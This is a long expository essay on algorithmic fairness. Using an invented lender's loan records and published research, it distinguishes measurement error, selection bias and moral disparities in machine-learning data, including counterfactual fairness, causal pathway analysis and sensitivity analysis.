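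One can argue that this is still ordinary measurement error. Annotators often disagree for mundane reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites a review of twenty years of research on computer-generated text, which found that researchers often gave annotators vague instructions and defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all. Clearer instructions and more annotators would remove some of the disagreement, much as repeated readings improve a measurement of height. Once a company defines toxicity precisely, it can have experts check a subsample and calculate the sensitivity and specificity of its labels. Health is also hard to define, yet Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one label measured it better than another.

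The error rates of labels depend on how the labeled category is defined. Suppose annotators flag 200 of 1,000 comments as toxic. If a toxic comment is one that would hurt a typical reader, perhaps 250 of the comments are toxic, including all 200 that were flagged. The labels then have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%. If a toxic comment is one whose author meant to hurt someone, perhaps only 150 are toxic, all of them among the 200. The labels then have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 94%. The correction formula gives a true rate of 25% under the first definition and 15% under the second, and both calculations are correct.

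More annotators would not settle which definition to use. Their average would approach the average opinion of the people the company recruits from, and a company that recruited elsewhere might get a different answer. Annotators also can't be treated as independent records, because they may share a mistake. If all of them think swearing is toxic, they will all label friendly swearing as toxic, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

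Researchers who use language models to grade text have a related problem. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, they usually validate these models by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. In SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, the original annotators scored fluency on a five-point scale and were told to consider whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. Of three later papers that had language models rate fluency, one used its own definition, one gave none, and one kept the original but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a speech disorder. A high correlation would show that the models and the annotators were responding to something similar, but it wouldn't show that they were responding to fluency.

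The ordinary-error view is right about labels that are wrong on any reasonable definition, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, and about any label once someone has chosen a definition. But choosing the definition is not itself a measurement, and Jacobs and Wallach describe disputes over it as disputes about values. They conclude only that people who measure contested constructs should state which understanding they are using.

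Both kinds of disagreement can affect the same label. A model based on test results gave Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. Her score may have been as unreliable as Tim Clifford's, in which case more years of test results would help. But even a perfectly stable score could have contradicted the reviews, because a teacher who raises test scores and a teacher whom parents and colleagues admire may be good in different ways. A school district training a model to find good teachers has to decide how much each kind of good teaching matters before it can say which label was wrong.

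## Accurate records of an unequal world

Suppose the lender gives loans to all 2,000 of its applicants and records every repayment correctly. In group A, 800 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, and in group B, 700 of the 1,000 did. Nobody is missing and no label is wrong, so the ten-point gap is real. Anyone who still calls these records biased must be objecting to the gap itself as unfair.

Changing the records would be the wrong remedy. Relabeling 100 of group B's defaults as repayments would give both groups a repayment rate of 80%, but it would also introduce measurement error, and a model trained on the new labels would recommend loans to people who can't repay them. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that AI researchers use the term "societal bias" for what sociologists have long studied as inequality, and that developers who blame the data often treat the inequality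 behind it as out of scope. The lender's case supports him, because anyone who objects to the ten-point gap is objecting to people's incomes, or to how lenders use them.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a test that accurate data can fail. A prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let G be a person's group, X everything else on record about them, and Ŷ(g) the prediction they would get if their group were g. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, every possible prediction y and any two groups g and g′,

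P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

Both sides describe the same people, those in group g with record x. The right-hand side gives what the model would have predicted for them if they had been in the other group and everything that group membership affects had changed too.

Answering that requires a structural causal model, which adds an equation for each variable to the causal graph. In the lender's case, an applicant's income depends on group and on background factors that group doesn't affect, and repayment depends on income and on other background factors. The analyst infers a person's background factors from their record, changes the group in the equations, and calculates the resulting income and prediction.

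Suppose the lender knows exact incomes, and assumes that an applicant who ranks in the middle of group B by income would have ranked in the middle of group A. Two thirds of A and one third of B have high incomes, so group makes a difference only to people in the middle third:

| Income rank within own group | Repayment rate in A | Repayment rate in B | Counterfactually fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
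| Top third | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Middle third | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Bottom third | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The predictions in the last column depend only on rank, which by assumption would be the same in either group. They average 75% for both groups, so the ten-point gap disappears. But they are less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.1725, compared with 0.165 for predictions that use income directly.

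This illustrates Kusner and colleagues' lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. Group membership does affect income, so deleting the group column from the data doesn't make the lender's model fair by this test. In some cases, deleting it makes a model less fair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and members of a certain race also prefer them but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour will overcharge members of that race, while one that also considers race can correct for the preference.

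They also argue that predicting loan default perfectly would not be counterfactually fair when group membership affects who defaults, even if default is "the objectively ideal measure for decision making". Their reason is that the effect may come from a world that "punishes individuals in a way that is out of their control".

They tried the method on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. A model that used race, sex, college grades and entrance-exam scores had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894. A model based on an estimate of each student's underlying "knowledge" had an error of 0.929, and one based on the parts of the scores that race and sex did not predict had an error of 0.918. The loss of accuracy was small, but the last two models are fair only if the assumed equations are right.

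Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. The lender's assumption about ranks, for example, implies that half of the low-income applicants in B would have had high incomes in A. If each person's income in A would instead have been a fresh draw, unrelated to their income in B, two thirds of those applicants would have had high incomes. Both assumptions fit every figure in the loan book. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies causal fairness to generated text, also assumes that ranks carry over when its other assumptions can't identify an effect.

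### Splitting the gap into pathways

A lender may care less about how each applicant's life might have gone than about what causes the ten-point gap. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) split a gap between groups into three parts. A direct effect runs straight from group to outcome. An indirect effect runs through variables that group influences, such as income. A spurious effect arises when something else is related to both group and outcome, as when one group happens to be older and older people repay more often.

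Write R(A) for whether a person would repay if their group were A, W(B) for the income they would have if their group were B, and R(A, W(B)) for whether they would repay if their group were A but their income were the one they would have had in B. Then:

- Direct effect = P(R(A, W(B))) − P(R(B))
- Indirect effect = P(R(A, W(B))) − P(R(A))
- Spurious effect for group g = P(R(g)) − P(R | g)

The indirect effect goes backwards, from A's incomes to B's, so it enters the total with a minus sign:

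gap = direct − indirect + (spurious for B − spurious for A)

The awkward quantity is R(A, W(B)), which nobody can observe, because it combines one group's treatment with the other group's income. If no hidden factor influences any two of group, income and repayment, the analyst can calculate its probability from the loan book by combining A's repayment rate at each income level with B's incomes:

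P(R(A, W(B))) = Σ P(R | A, w) × P(w | B) = (90% × 1/3) + (60% × 2/3) = 70%

The same assumption makes P(R(A)) equal to A's actual rate, 80%, and P(R(B)) equal to B's, 70%. So:

- Direct effect: 70% − 70% = 0
- Indirect effect: 70% − 80% = −10 points
- Spurious effects: 80% − 80% = 0 for A, and 70% − 70% = 0 for B
- Gap: 0 − (−10) + 0 = 10 points

Income accounts for all ten points. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses another version of the formula, which moves from B's incomes to A's and gives +10 points without the change of sign. The two versions agree here because income affects repayment equally in both groups.

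The result depends heavily on the assumption about hidden factors. Suppose wealthy parents help people both to get high incomes and to repay loans, and the lender has no record of parents' wealth. If people in group B need more family help to reach a high income, B's high earners will have wealthier parents than A's. B's high earners might then repay as often as A's only because their parents help them, and a direct disadvantage of belonging to B would not show in the figures.

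"Direct" also means only that an effect doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. If the lender had no record of income, all ten points would count as direct.

A direct effect can average zero even when a decision-maker discriminates. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a startup where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the two effects cancel, so an analyst has to look at the age groups separately to find them.

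With real data, the causal graph itself is open to dispute. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) breaks down the gender gap in income in Adult, a widely used set of US census records. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and under the assumed graph about 16 of those points were a direct effect of gender. In *Causal Humility* (2026), algorithms try to infer the graph from the same dataset. One finds several pathways from sex to salary, while another finds a direct link from sex but no pathway from race. No pathway from race, sex, age or marital status appears as a clear causal route in all three graphs compared. An analyst who reports the size of a pathway's effect therefore needs to defend the graph too.

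### From the size of a pathway to a verdict

For the invented lender, the graph is correct by stipulation. Even so, the calculation does not settle whether the lender may use income:

1. The causal analysis gives the size of each pathway, which is zero for the direct one and ten points for the one through income.
2. Calling a pathway unjust requires a moral premise, for instance about why incomes differ or about what a lender may consider.
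3. No causal estimate supplies that premise.

One person may think lenders can fairly consider anything that affects an applicant's ability to repay, while another may think nobody should pay more for credit because of a disadvantage that comes with the group they were born into. Both can accept that the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is ten points.

Researchers who use these methods generally supply the premise by labelling the pathways. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen job applicants, classes some résumé variables as job-relevant qualifications and others as stand-ins for race or sex. A footnote says that the moral reading of these pathways depends on "legal and societal contexts". *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) discusses test questions that one group answers correctly more often than another. It treats the part of the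 difference due to ability as permissible, because ability is a legitimate reason for different results. That seems sensible for a maths test, but calling the reason "legitimate" is a moral judgement that someone made before any calculation.

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. They say that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that can't be answered with data.

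### Does past discrimination settle it?

A critic of the lender might reply that history can show whether the gap in repayment is unfair. Suppose researchers trace the whole income gap to employers who refused for decades to hire people from group B for well-paid jobs. Traag and Waltman hold that a bias makes every later outcome it affects unfair. In their example, gender has an unjustified effect on how much researchers publish, which makes the allocation of faculty positions unfair even if hiring committees consider only publications and citations. By the same reasoning, the employers' unfair hiring makes the gap in repayment unfair.

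This reply is right that causes matter. Many people hold conditional views, such as that lenders may use income unless discrimination produced the difference in income. For them, the historical evidence could decide the case, but only because they already hold that view. The researchers found that employers turned people away because of their group. The judgment that this was wrong is also a moral premise, though one so widely shared that it is easy to overlook.

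An argument that the lender itself has obligations to group B needs a further premise, because the lender and the critic agree about the history but disagree about who should bear its costs. The lender could say that employers or the state should compensate group B, and that cheaper loans would pass the bill to other borrowers, who did nothing wrong. The critic could answer that charging people more because others have wronged them adds to the wrong, and that the lender profits from doing so.

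People don't always need the history to object either. Suppose group B consists of people with an illness that limits how many hours they can work, and no employer has ever treated them unfairly. Some people would still object to a lender that charged group B more.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine a rule for when decision-makers must satisfy statistical parity, which means selecting the same share of each group. The rule requires parity if, and only if, unjust social conditions or measurement errors produced the differences between groups in the features used for prediction. To state the rule precisely, they distinguish people's potential at birth, the abilities they later develop, and what employers or lenders measure. Unequal schooling can create a gap between potential and developed ability, and a bad proxy can create a gap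 between ability and what is measured. They use two counterexamples to reject the rule as a universal principle, and conclude that whether the differences are just does not, by itself, determine whether to require parity.

A law can supply the missing premise for practical purposes. Traag and Waltman cite the US case Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required applicants to have a high-school diploma, and race affected their chances of having one. The court ruled that the company's business needs didn't justify the requirement. The ruling depended on both the causal effect of race on diplomas and a legal standard for which requirements an employer may impose.

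### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The argument's first premise is that an analyst can measure the separate pathways from a group to an outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this premise for groups such as sexes and races. Splitting an effect into pathways requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one causal link without changing any other link or the meaning of any variable. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so nobody can change them without also changing what sex is.

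They draw an analogy with religion. Believing in the authority of the Pope is part of what Catholicism is. The belief does not cause people to be Catholic, or result from their being Catholic, in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. A modular model would allow an analyst to move every Catholic from Sunday Mass to a Saturday service at a synagogue, and then calculate the other effects of "Catholic" as though the religion were unchanged.

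Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in the field. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual analysis treats choice of department as an indirect pathway and asks whether any direct effect of sex remains. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in this society, and part of what makes sex discrimination a serious wrong. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but it is not discrimination of the same sort, because society doesn't steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

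If having low-paid work is part of what it means to belong to group B, then it isn't clear what it would mean for B to have group A's incomes, because it would then be a different kind of group.

Kusner and colleagues respond that changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. Traag and Waltman concede that it is hard to say what else would change if a man had been a woman, such as his clothes and hairstyle, but they point out that the same problem arises for less contentious causes. Researchers who ask whether interdisciplinary papers get fewer citations also have to decide whether a paper's topic and writing style would change along with its interdisciplinarity.

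A narrower answer is to study perceived race or sex. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, note that researchers can sometimes change what a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application. This works well for questions about loan officers, because an experimenter could send them applications that differ only in having a name typical of A or of B, and compare the approval rates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt the usual interpretation of such experiments, but the experiments do at least measure the effect of changing the name. They can't measure the effect of group on income, which builds up over a lifetime of schooling, work and other people's expectations.

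Part of the lender's result doesn't depend on this dispute. Borrowers with equal incomes repaid equally often in both groups, and combining A's repayment rates with B's incomes gives 70%, whether or not group membership causes anything. The objection applies to the further claim that people in B would have repaid more often had they belonged to A. It also doesn't remove the need for a moral premise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to model what makes up a social group before debating fairness, but they acknowledge that such a model would not determine which ways of treating the group are wrong.

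### Who applies in the first place

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept that sex can be a cause but question two assumptions made by most causal fairness models. The first is that background factors are independent of one another, and the second is that nothing else in the model influences group membership. Together, these assumptions imply that if the men in a dataset had been born female, they would, as a group, look just like the women in it. That would be reasonable in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets a treatment, and it may be roughly true of sex at birth in a whole population. It is much less plausible for people who applied to law school, because some of the men who applied might never have gone to college if they had been women.

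They give the example of a disability that halves the time a student can study. A student who has it and still earns the grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding candidate without it. The standard model would compare this student to an average applicant without the disability.

The lender's records also have this problem, even though they are complete, because people choose whether to apply. If people in group B apply only when they are unusually determined, an applicant who ranks in the middle of B might have ranked near the top of A. The prediction of 75% for the middle third would then be too low by the lender's definition of fairness.

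Fawkes and colleagues prove that the standard models are wrong for some datasets. People are included in the Adult dataset if they meet certain conditions, such as working a positive number of hours and earning more than $100 a year. Fawkes and colleagues calculate that women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. For a standard model to be right, a woman's chance of being included, divided by the average for women, must equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average for men. A woman who meets all the conditions is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 210%, which is impossible.

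This weakens the estimate that 16 of the 19 points in Adult are a direct effect of gender, because the usual guarantee that such effects can be estimated assumes a model of this kind. Fawkes and colleagues also show that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of these models must give both groups the same distribution of predictions, as the lender's 90%, 75% and 60% do. They argue that if the model is wrong, the predictor achieves only this statistical equality, which has no causal meaning. They leave race out of their proofs because they think the assumption fails for race even in the whole population, since race is related from birth to family income, education and neighbourhood.

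### Fair policies that nobody would choose

Even when the causal model is correct, a causal definition of fairness can lead to strange decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate admissions to a college with 100,000 applicants. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and test scores. Decision-makers want more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group, but they weigh the two aims differently. For each causal definition of fairness tested, the best policy that satisfied it gave fewer graduates and less diversity than another policy the college could have chosen. Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores.

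A version of the lender's problem shows why. Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant's income is high or low, and keeps the assumption that people would have the same rank in either group. High-income applicants in B would also have had high incomes in A, so high earners in both groups must have the same chance of a loan. Call it h, and let l be the chance for low-income applicants in B. Half of the high-income applicants in A would have had low incomes in B, so counterfactual fairness requires

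h = ½h + ½l

which means that l = h. Low-income applicants in A would also have had low incomes in B, so their chance must be the same too. The lender has to run a lottery.

Suppose it can make 1,000 loans. A lottery gives about 500 to each group, and 750 borrowers repay. The lender could instead choose by income and group:

| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High-income applicants in A who get loans | 333 | 467 |
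| Low-income applicants in A who get loans | 167 | 0 |
| High-income applicants in B who get loans | 167 | 333 |
| Low-income applicants in B who get loans | 333 | 200 |
| Total loans to group B | 500 | 533 |
| Loans repaid | 750 | 840 |

The alternative gives more loans to group B and gets more loans repaid, so anyone who cares about either aim should prefer it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or a version of it that blocks only certain pathways, is worse than some alternative for every decision-maker of this kind. Counterfactual fairness doesn't always require a strict lottery, though. The college wouldn't need one, for example, if changing someone's race would change their test score by a fixed amount, because it could then set a different cutoff for each group.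 Similarly, the lender doesn't need one when it knows exact incomes and can rank people within their groups. But small changes can also produce odd rules. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, then under counterfactual fairness it could select only by age.

The theorem concerns decision-makers' aims, not the interests of every applicant. The 333 low-income applicants in A have an even chance of a loan under the lottery and no chance under the alternative, even though the lender accepts 200 people from B with equally low incomes. They could reasonably complain of unequal treatment. Someone who thinks the lender owes applicants counterfactual fairness for its own sake can accept both the theorem and the 90 lost repayments. A lender that adopted the rule to help group B would find it harder to defend on those grounds, because group B gets fewer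 loans as a result.

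## Whether the kinds of bias can be told apart

The invented lender's records can have two faults at once. If its officers follow unrecorded impressions and its software misses one in ten of group B's repayments, the recorded repayment rates are 87.8% for group A and 76.8% for group B. Both are higher than the true rates among all applicants. The gap between them, 11 percentage points, is close to the true gap of ten, but only by accident, because the officers' choices narrowed the gap and the software widened it again.

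Very different lenders could have exactly the same loan book. In each row below, the lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and records 720 repayments out of 820 loans in A and 315 out of 410 in B:

| How the records arose | Would repay in A | Would repay in B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers follow their impressions, and the software misses one in ten of B's repayments | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
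| The lender picks borrowers by lottery and records everything correctly | 87.8% | 76.8% | 11 points |
| The lender picks borrowers by lottery, and the software misses one in eight of B's repayments | 87.8% | 87.8% | None |
| The records are correct, but officers approve 96% of A's repayers and 40% of its defaulters, against 42% of B's repayers and 38% of its defaulters | 75% | 75% | None |

Explanations that predict the same data are *observationally equivalent*, so neither the size of a gap nor more records of the same kind would reveal its source. The source matters because each lender needs a different remedy. The third should repair its software, which would eliminate the gap. The fourth has good software, but its officers judge group B hardly better than chance. The second has nothing to repair in its records, so anyone who objects to its gap is objecting to a real difference, not a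 recording error.

### Patterns that rule some explanations out

More detailed records can sometimes narrow down which kind of bias is present. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world observed only through a faulty dataset, and work out what traces wrong labels and missing cases would each leave. They assume that the chance of either fault depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

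If we assume only that both groups have the same true rate, selection can reproduce any dataset, as in the table's last row. Wrong labels are easier to rule out. If the software misses some of a group's repayments at random, no type of borrower in that group will have a perfect record. So random mislabelling can't explain a gap between the groups if each group's records include some types of borrower who always repay and others who always default.

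A stronger assumption gives clearer traces. Suppose people with the same income are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, and group A's records are correct. Group B's records would then depend on the fault:

| Income | Repayment rate in A | Recorded in B if the software misses one repayment in ten | Recorded in B if repayers are half as likely as defaulters to enter the data |
|---|---|---|---|
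| High | 90% | 81% | 81.8% |
| Middle | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 54% | 42.9% |

The software multiplies each repayment rate by 0.9, while selection halves the odds of repayment. The resulting rates are almost the same at high incomes but 11 percentage points apart at low ones, so a lender with enough borrowers at each income level could tell the two faults apart.

It could not tell either of them from a real difference. If people in B truly repaid at rates of 81%, 67.5% and 54%, correct records would look just like the software's, and only the assumption about income rules this out. The severity of the fault is also uncertain, because halved odds could mean that half of B's repayers are missing or that half of A's defaulters are. Favier and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests require knowing the recorded probabilities exactly, and that real faults may depend on more than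 group and outcome.

Mistaking one kind of bias for another can lead a developer to make a model worse. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half a low one, and 90% of people with high incomes and 60% of those with low incomes would repay, which makes 75% of each group overall. If B's repayers are half as likely as its defaulters to enter the data, the people from B who remain have lower incomes on average than the whole group. A correct model's predictions then average 73.2% for them, against 75% for A. A developer who adjusted the model until the averages matched would make its predictions wrong. Favier and colleagues use this effect to explain why, in earlier simulations, such adjustments brought models closer to the truth when labels were wrong but overshot when cases were missing.

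### What each remedy needs

Each kind of bias has its own tools, and each tool depends on information that the dataset alone doesn't supply:

| Kind of bias | Standard | Tool | Assumption or outside data needed | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator bias | The true value of the estimand | Calculating the estimator's average over repeated samples | Knowledge of how the sample was drawn | How much bias to accept for a smaller typical error |
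| Selection bias | The target population | Weighting, worst-case bounds, or random assignment to decision-makers | Data on the people left out, or an assumption about why they are missing | Which population to study |
| Measurement error | The construct | Correcting for known error rates | A checked subsample or independent records | How to define the construct |
| Normative disparity | A moral requirement | Splitting the gap into causal pathways | A defensible causal graph, usually with no hidden common causes | Which pathways are unjust, and who should put them right |

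Someone using this table has to know which rows apply, and often several do. Correcting only one fault can make an estimate less accurate. If the lender with two faults repaired only its software, its recorded gap would fall from 11 points to 2.4, while the true gap is 10.

### How far a conclusion could move

When the outside information is missing, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, like the one for arrest records, to see how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a program that does it for fairness measures. The program needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, and the analysis has four steps:

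1. The analyst draws a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the data they want. For missed repayments, the graph has one variable for the true outcome and another for the recorded one.
2. The analyst chooses a number for the severity of the fault, such as the share of outcomes recorded wrongly, and adds any other assumptions, for instance that the software never records a default as a repayment.
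3. The program searches every causal model that fits the graph, the data and the assumptions, and finds the smallest and largest values that the fairness measure could have.
4. The analyst repeats the search with more severe faults, to see when the range becomes too wide to be useful.

The search is feasible because each variable takes only a few values. One variable can therefore respond to others in only finitely many ways, so a causal model can be written as a list of probabilities for those responses.

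The lender's model with equal error rates wrongly clears 30% of defaulters in each group, which is 60 of 200 in A and 90 of 300 in B. Suppose that up to 40 of the 2,000 recorded outcomes are wrong, and that each wrong one is a repayment recorded as a default. If all 40 belong to people in A whom the model cleared, then A has only 160 true defaulters and the model cleared 20 of them, or 12.5%. If all 40 belong to people it cleared in B, then B has only 260 true defaulters and the model cleared 50 of them, or 19.2%. So even though the recorded false positive rates are equal and at least 98% of the records are correct, A's true rate could be anywhere from 17.5 points below B's to 10.8 points above it.

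Fawkes and colleagues first checked how common such faults are in 14 benchmark datasets, which researchers use to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% had a proxy for a label and 85% had selection bias. (They give the number of datasets as 14, but these percentages fit 13, and their appendix classifies 12.)

Their third fault, also present in 85% of the datasets, arises when a decision-maker's other policies affect the outcome. If a lender charges group B higher interest rates, more of the group's borrowers may default, and accurate records will then make B look like a worse risk. The records correctly show how people repaid at the rates they were charged, but they are misleading about how people would repay at equal rates, so whether they are biased depends on which of the two the lender wants to know. Every dataset the researchers counted had at least one of the three faults. They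 left out census datasets such as Adult because these aren't tied to a particular decision, and the researchers could not judge bias without one.

They then trained three types of model on the benchmark datasets, this time including Adult, to satisfy various fairness measures, and calculated how far each measure could be from its apparent value. Demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group, was the least fragile, and measures that require predictions to be equally reliable in both groups were the most fragile. Error rates fell in between, though equalized odds, which requires both kinds of error rate to match, was more fragile than either rate alone. In Adult, if 5% of people had wrong labels and another 5% were missing from the data, the upper bound for equalized odds reached its maximum, meaning that a model that seemed perfectly fair by that measure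 could have been as unfair as possible.

This order is an average, and it varied between datasets. It would not hold for the lender. With the same 40 errors, the difference in false positive rates can vary by about 28 points, but the difference in predictive value can vary by only 11, because the model clears far more people than the number who default.

Which measures are robust also depends on the fault. Suppose the software misses a random tenth of B's repayments. The recorded repayers are then a random sample of the true ones, so the lender can still correctly measure the share of repayers its model approves (the true positive rate). But the recorded defaulters now include people who repaid, which distorts the false positive rate. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result for training. When a past decision-maker overlooked some qualified people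 in a disadvantaged group, a model trained to equalise true positive rates still does so on correct data, but one trained to equalise false positive rates doesn't. If random defaults are instead recorded as repayments, Fawkes and colleagues show that the false positive rate is the one that can still be measured correctly. An analyst therefore needs some idea of which fault the data have before choosing a robust measure.

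Robustness is also a poor reason for choosing a standard of fairness. A check of demographic parity ignores labels, so wrong labels can't affect it, but it also can't detect a model that approves the wrong people in one group. A narrow range doesn't always mean that the data are good, since an unrealistic assumption can narrow it too. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which produce the result.

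### Different groups or a skewed measure

Arguments over a gap between groups often come down to two rival assumptions, which *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal". The first holds that the data accurately reflect the trait they are meant to measure, so a recorded difference is real. The second holds that the trait is distributed the same way in each group, so any recorded difference comes from the measure. The paper gives the example of a college that wants to admit students with grit but has only a survey in which applicants rate their own grit. If one group scores lower, its members may have less grit or may answer such questions differently, and the scores would be the same either way.

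The two assumptions call for different models. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, propose that a model's decisions should not differ between groups by more than the construct does. The lender's records show a gap of 11 points. Someone who thinks the groups are equal should want a model that approves the same share of each. Someone who thinks the records are accurate can accept a gap of up to 11 points, and under that assumption the rule supports equal error rates. Equal predictive value doesn't enforce the rule under either assumption, because it allows a gap of any size. Yeom and Tschantz think both assumptions are unlikely to be true in practice, and they add a family of intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the data are. The lender with two faults fits an intermediate assumption, because its groups differ and its software is also skewed.

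Mistaking a real difference between groups for a skewed measure, or the reverse, harms someone. According to Friedler and colleagues, if groups really differ, equalising their outcomes gives members of the stronger group worse decisions than less able members of the other. If the measure is skewed, taking it at face value does the same to members of the group whose ability it understates.

The recorded data can't show which assumption is correct, but other data sometimes can. Bank statements would show whether the lender's software hides repayments, just as blood tests helped show that medical spending understated Black patients' needs, but no comparable data exists for grit.

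Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but decision-makers should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things beyond people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this merges measurement bias with what they call "life's bias", the gap that unequal lives create between people's potential and their abilities.

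Their objection shows why measurement error and normative disparity are worth distinguishing even when they lead to the same calculation. Two critics might both demand that the lender approve the same share of applicants from A and B. One says the lender's software hides B's repayments, which bank statements could disprove. The other says people in B shouldn't be penalized for having had fewer chances to earn a high income, which is a moral claim that bank statements can't test.

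### Whether values merge the four kinds

A more radical argument is that the four kinds were never really separate, because values enter into all of them. It draws on the philosophy of science, where Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Heather Douglas developed the point in 2000. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. Johnson applies it to machine learning with the example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other objects. People would accept more errors from it if it turned on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid collisions.

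Lenders face the same choice when they set a cut-off. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, a firm that cares only about profit should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is at least

L / (G + L)

where G is its gain from a repaid loan and L its loss from a default. If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the cut-off is 80%, and the invented lender approves only people with high incomes. If the two amounts are equal, the cut-off is 50% and it approves everyone. A lender that also cared about the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid would choose a lower cut-off than profit alone recommends.

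The argument for merging the kinds extends this point to every standard in the comparison table. Someone decides whether a hiring program should be fair to the people who apply to one firm or to everyone who applies for similar jobs. Someone also decides whether health means having few diagnoses or low medical bills, and how large an error to tolerate. Each decision reflects what that person cares about. On this view, every charge of bias is a claim that the data serve the wrong values, and calling some charges "statistical" only makes them sound neutral.

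Johnson argues that no clean line separates truth-seeking values from social and political ones. That would support this conclusion about data, though she doesn't draw it herself. The usual list of truth-seeking values comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and includes accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. As Sterkenburg recounts, Helen Longino questioned the value of consistency with accepted theories. If those theories have made gender invisible, preferring hypotheses that agree with them helps keep it invisible, even if the preference sounds neutral.

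The argument is right that people choose standards for reasons beyond the data, but a question chosen because of someone's values can still have a factual answer. Group B's repayment rate was 70% among applicants and 65% among everyone who wanted a loan, regardless of the lender's or a regulator's motives.

Sterkenburg distinguishes between values that cause a choice and values that serve as reasons for it. Values are among the causes of every machine-learning project, since somebody wanted to carry it out, so we learn little about an algorithm by finding them in its history. We learn more by asking whether they served as reasons. The lender's wish for profit may be a good reason to check group B's repayments, but it is no reason to believe that 350 borrowers repaid rather than 315. Only evidence such as bank statements can support that belief.

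Inductive risk affects how people use the evidence. After checking 82 borrowers, the lender could narrow group B's corrected repayment rate only to between about 79% and 93%. A lender worried about losses might want more checks before treating the group as safe, while a regulator worried about unfair refusals might think the evidence was already good enough. Their values lead them to disagree about when to act, but both can accept the range, and both would be wrong to report that the rate was 60%.

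The kinds of bias therefore remain distinct, though a complaint can change from one kind to another. If two people agree that applicants are the right population, they can use application forms and a lenient officer's results to check whether the loan book misrepresents applicants. But if one says the lender should have counted people who never applied, they disagree about the standard, even if both still call the problem selection bias.

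Johnson considers a similar fallback for people who want inference to be free of values. They could apply that ideal only to updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence. She answers that a program limited to this would have very little use. That seems right for the lender. If a program took the 410 records from group B as given, and chose no population, construct or cut-off, the lender couldn't use it to decide whom to lend to. But a lender with values can still distinguish a miscount from an injustice, as long as some claims about the records can turn out false whatever anyone wants.

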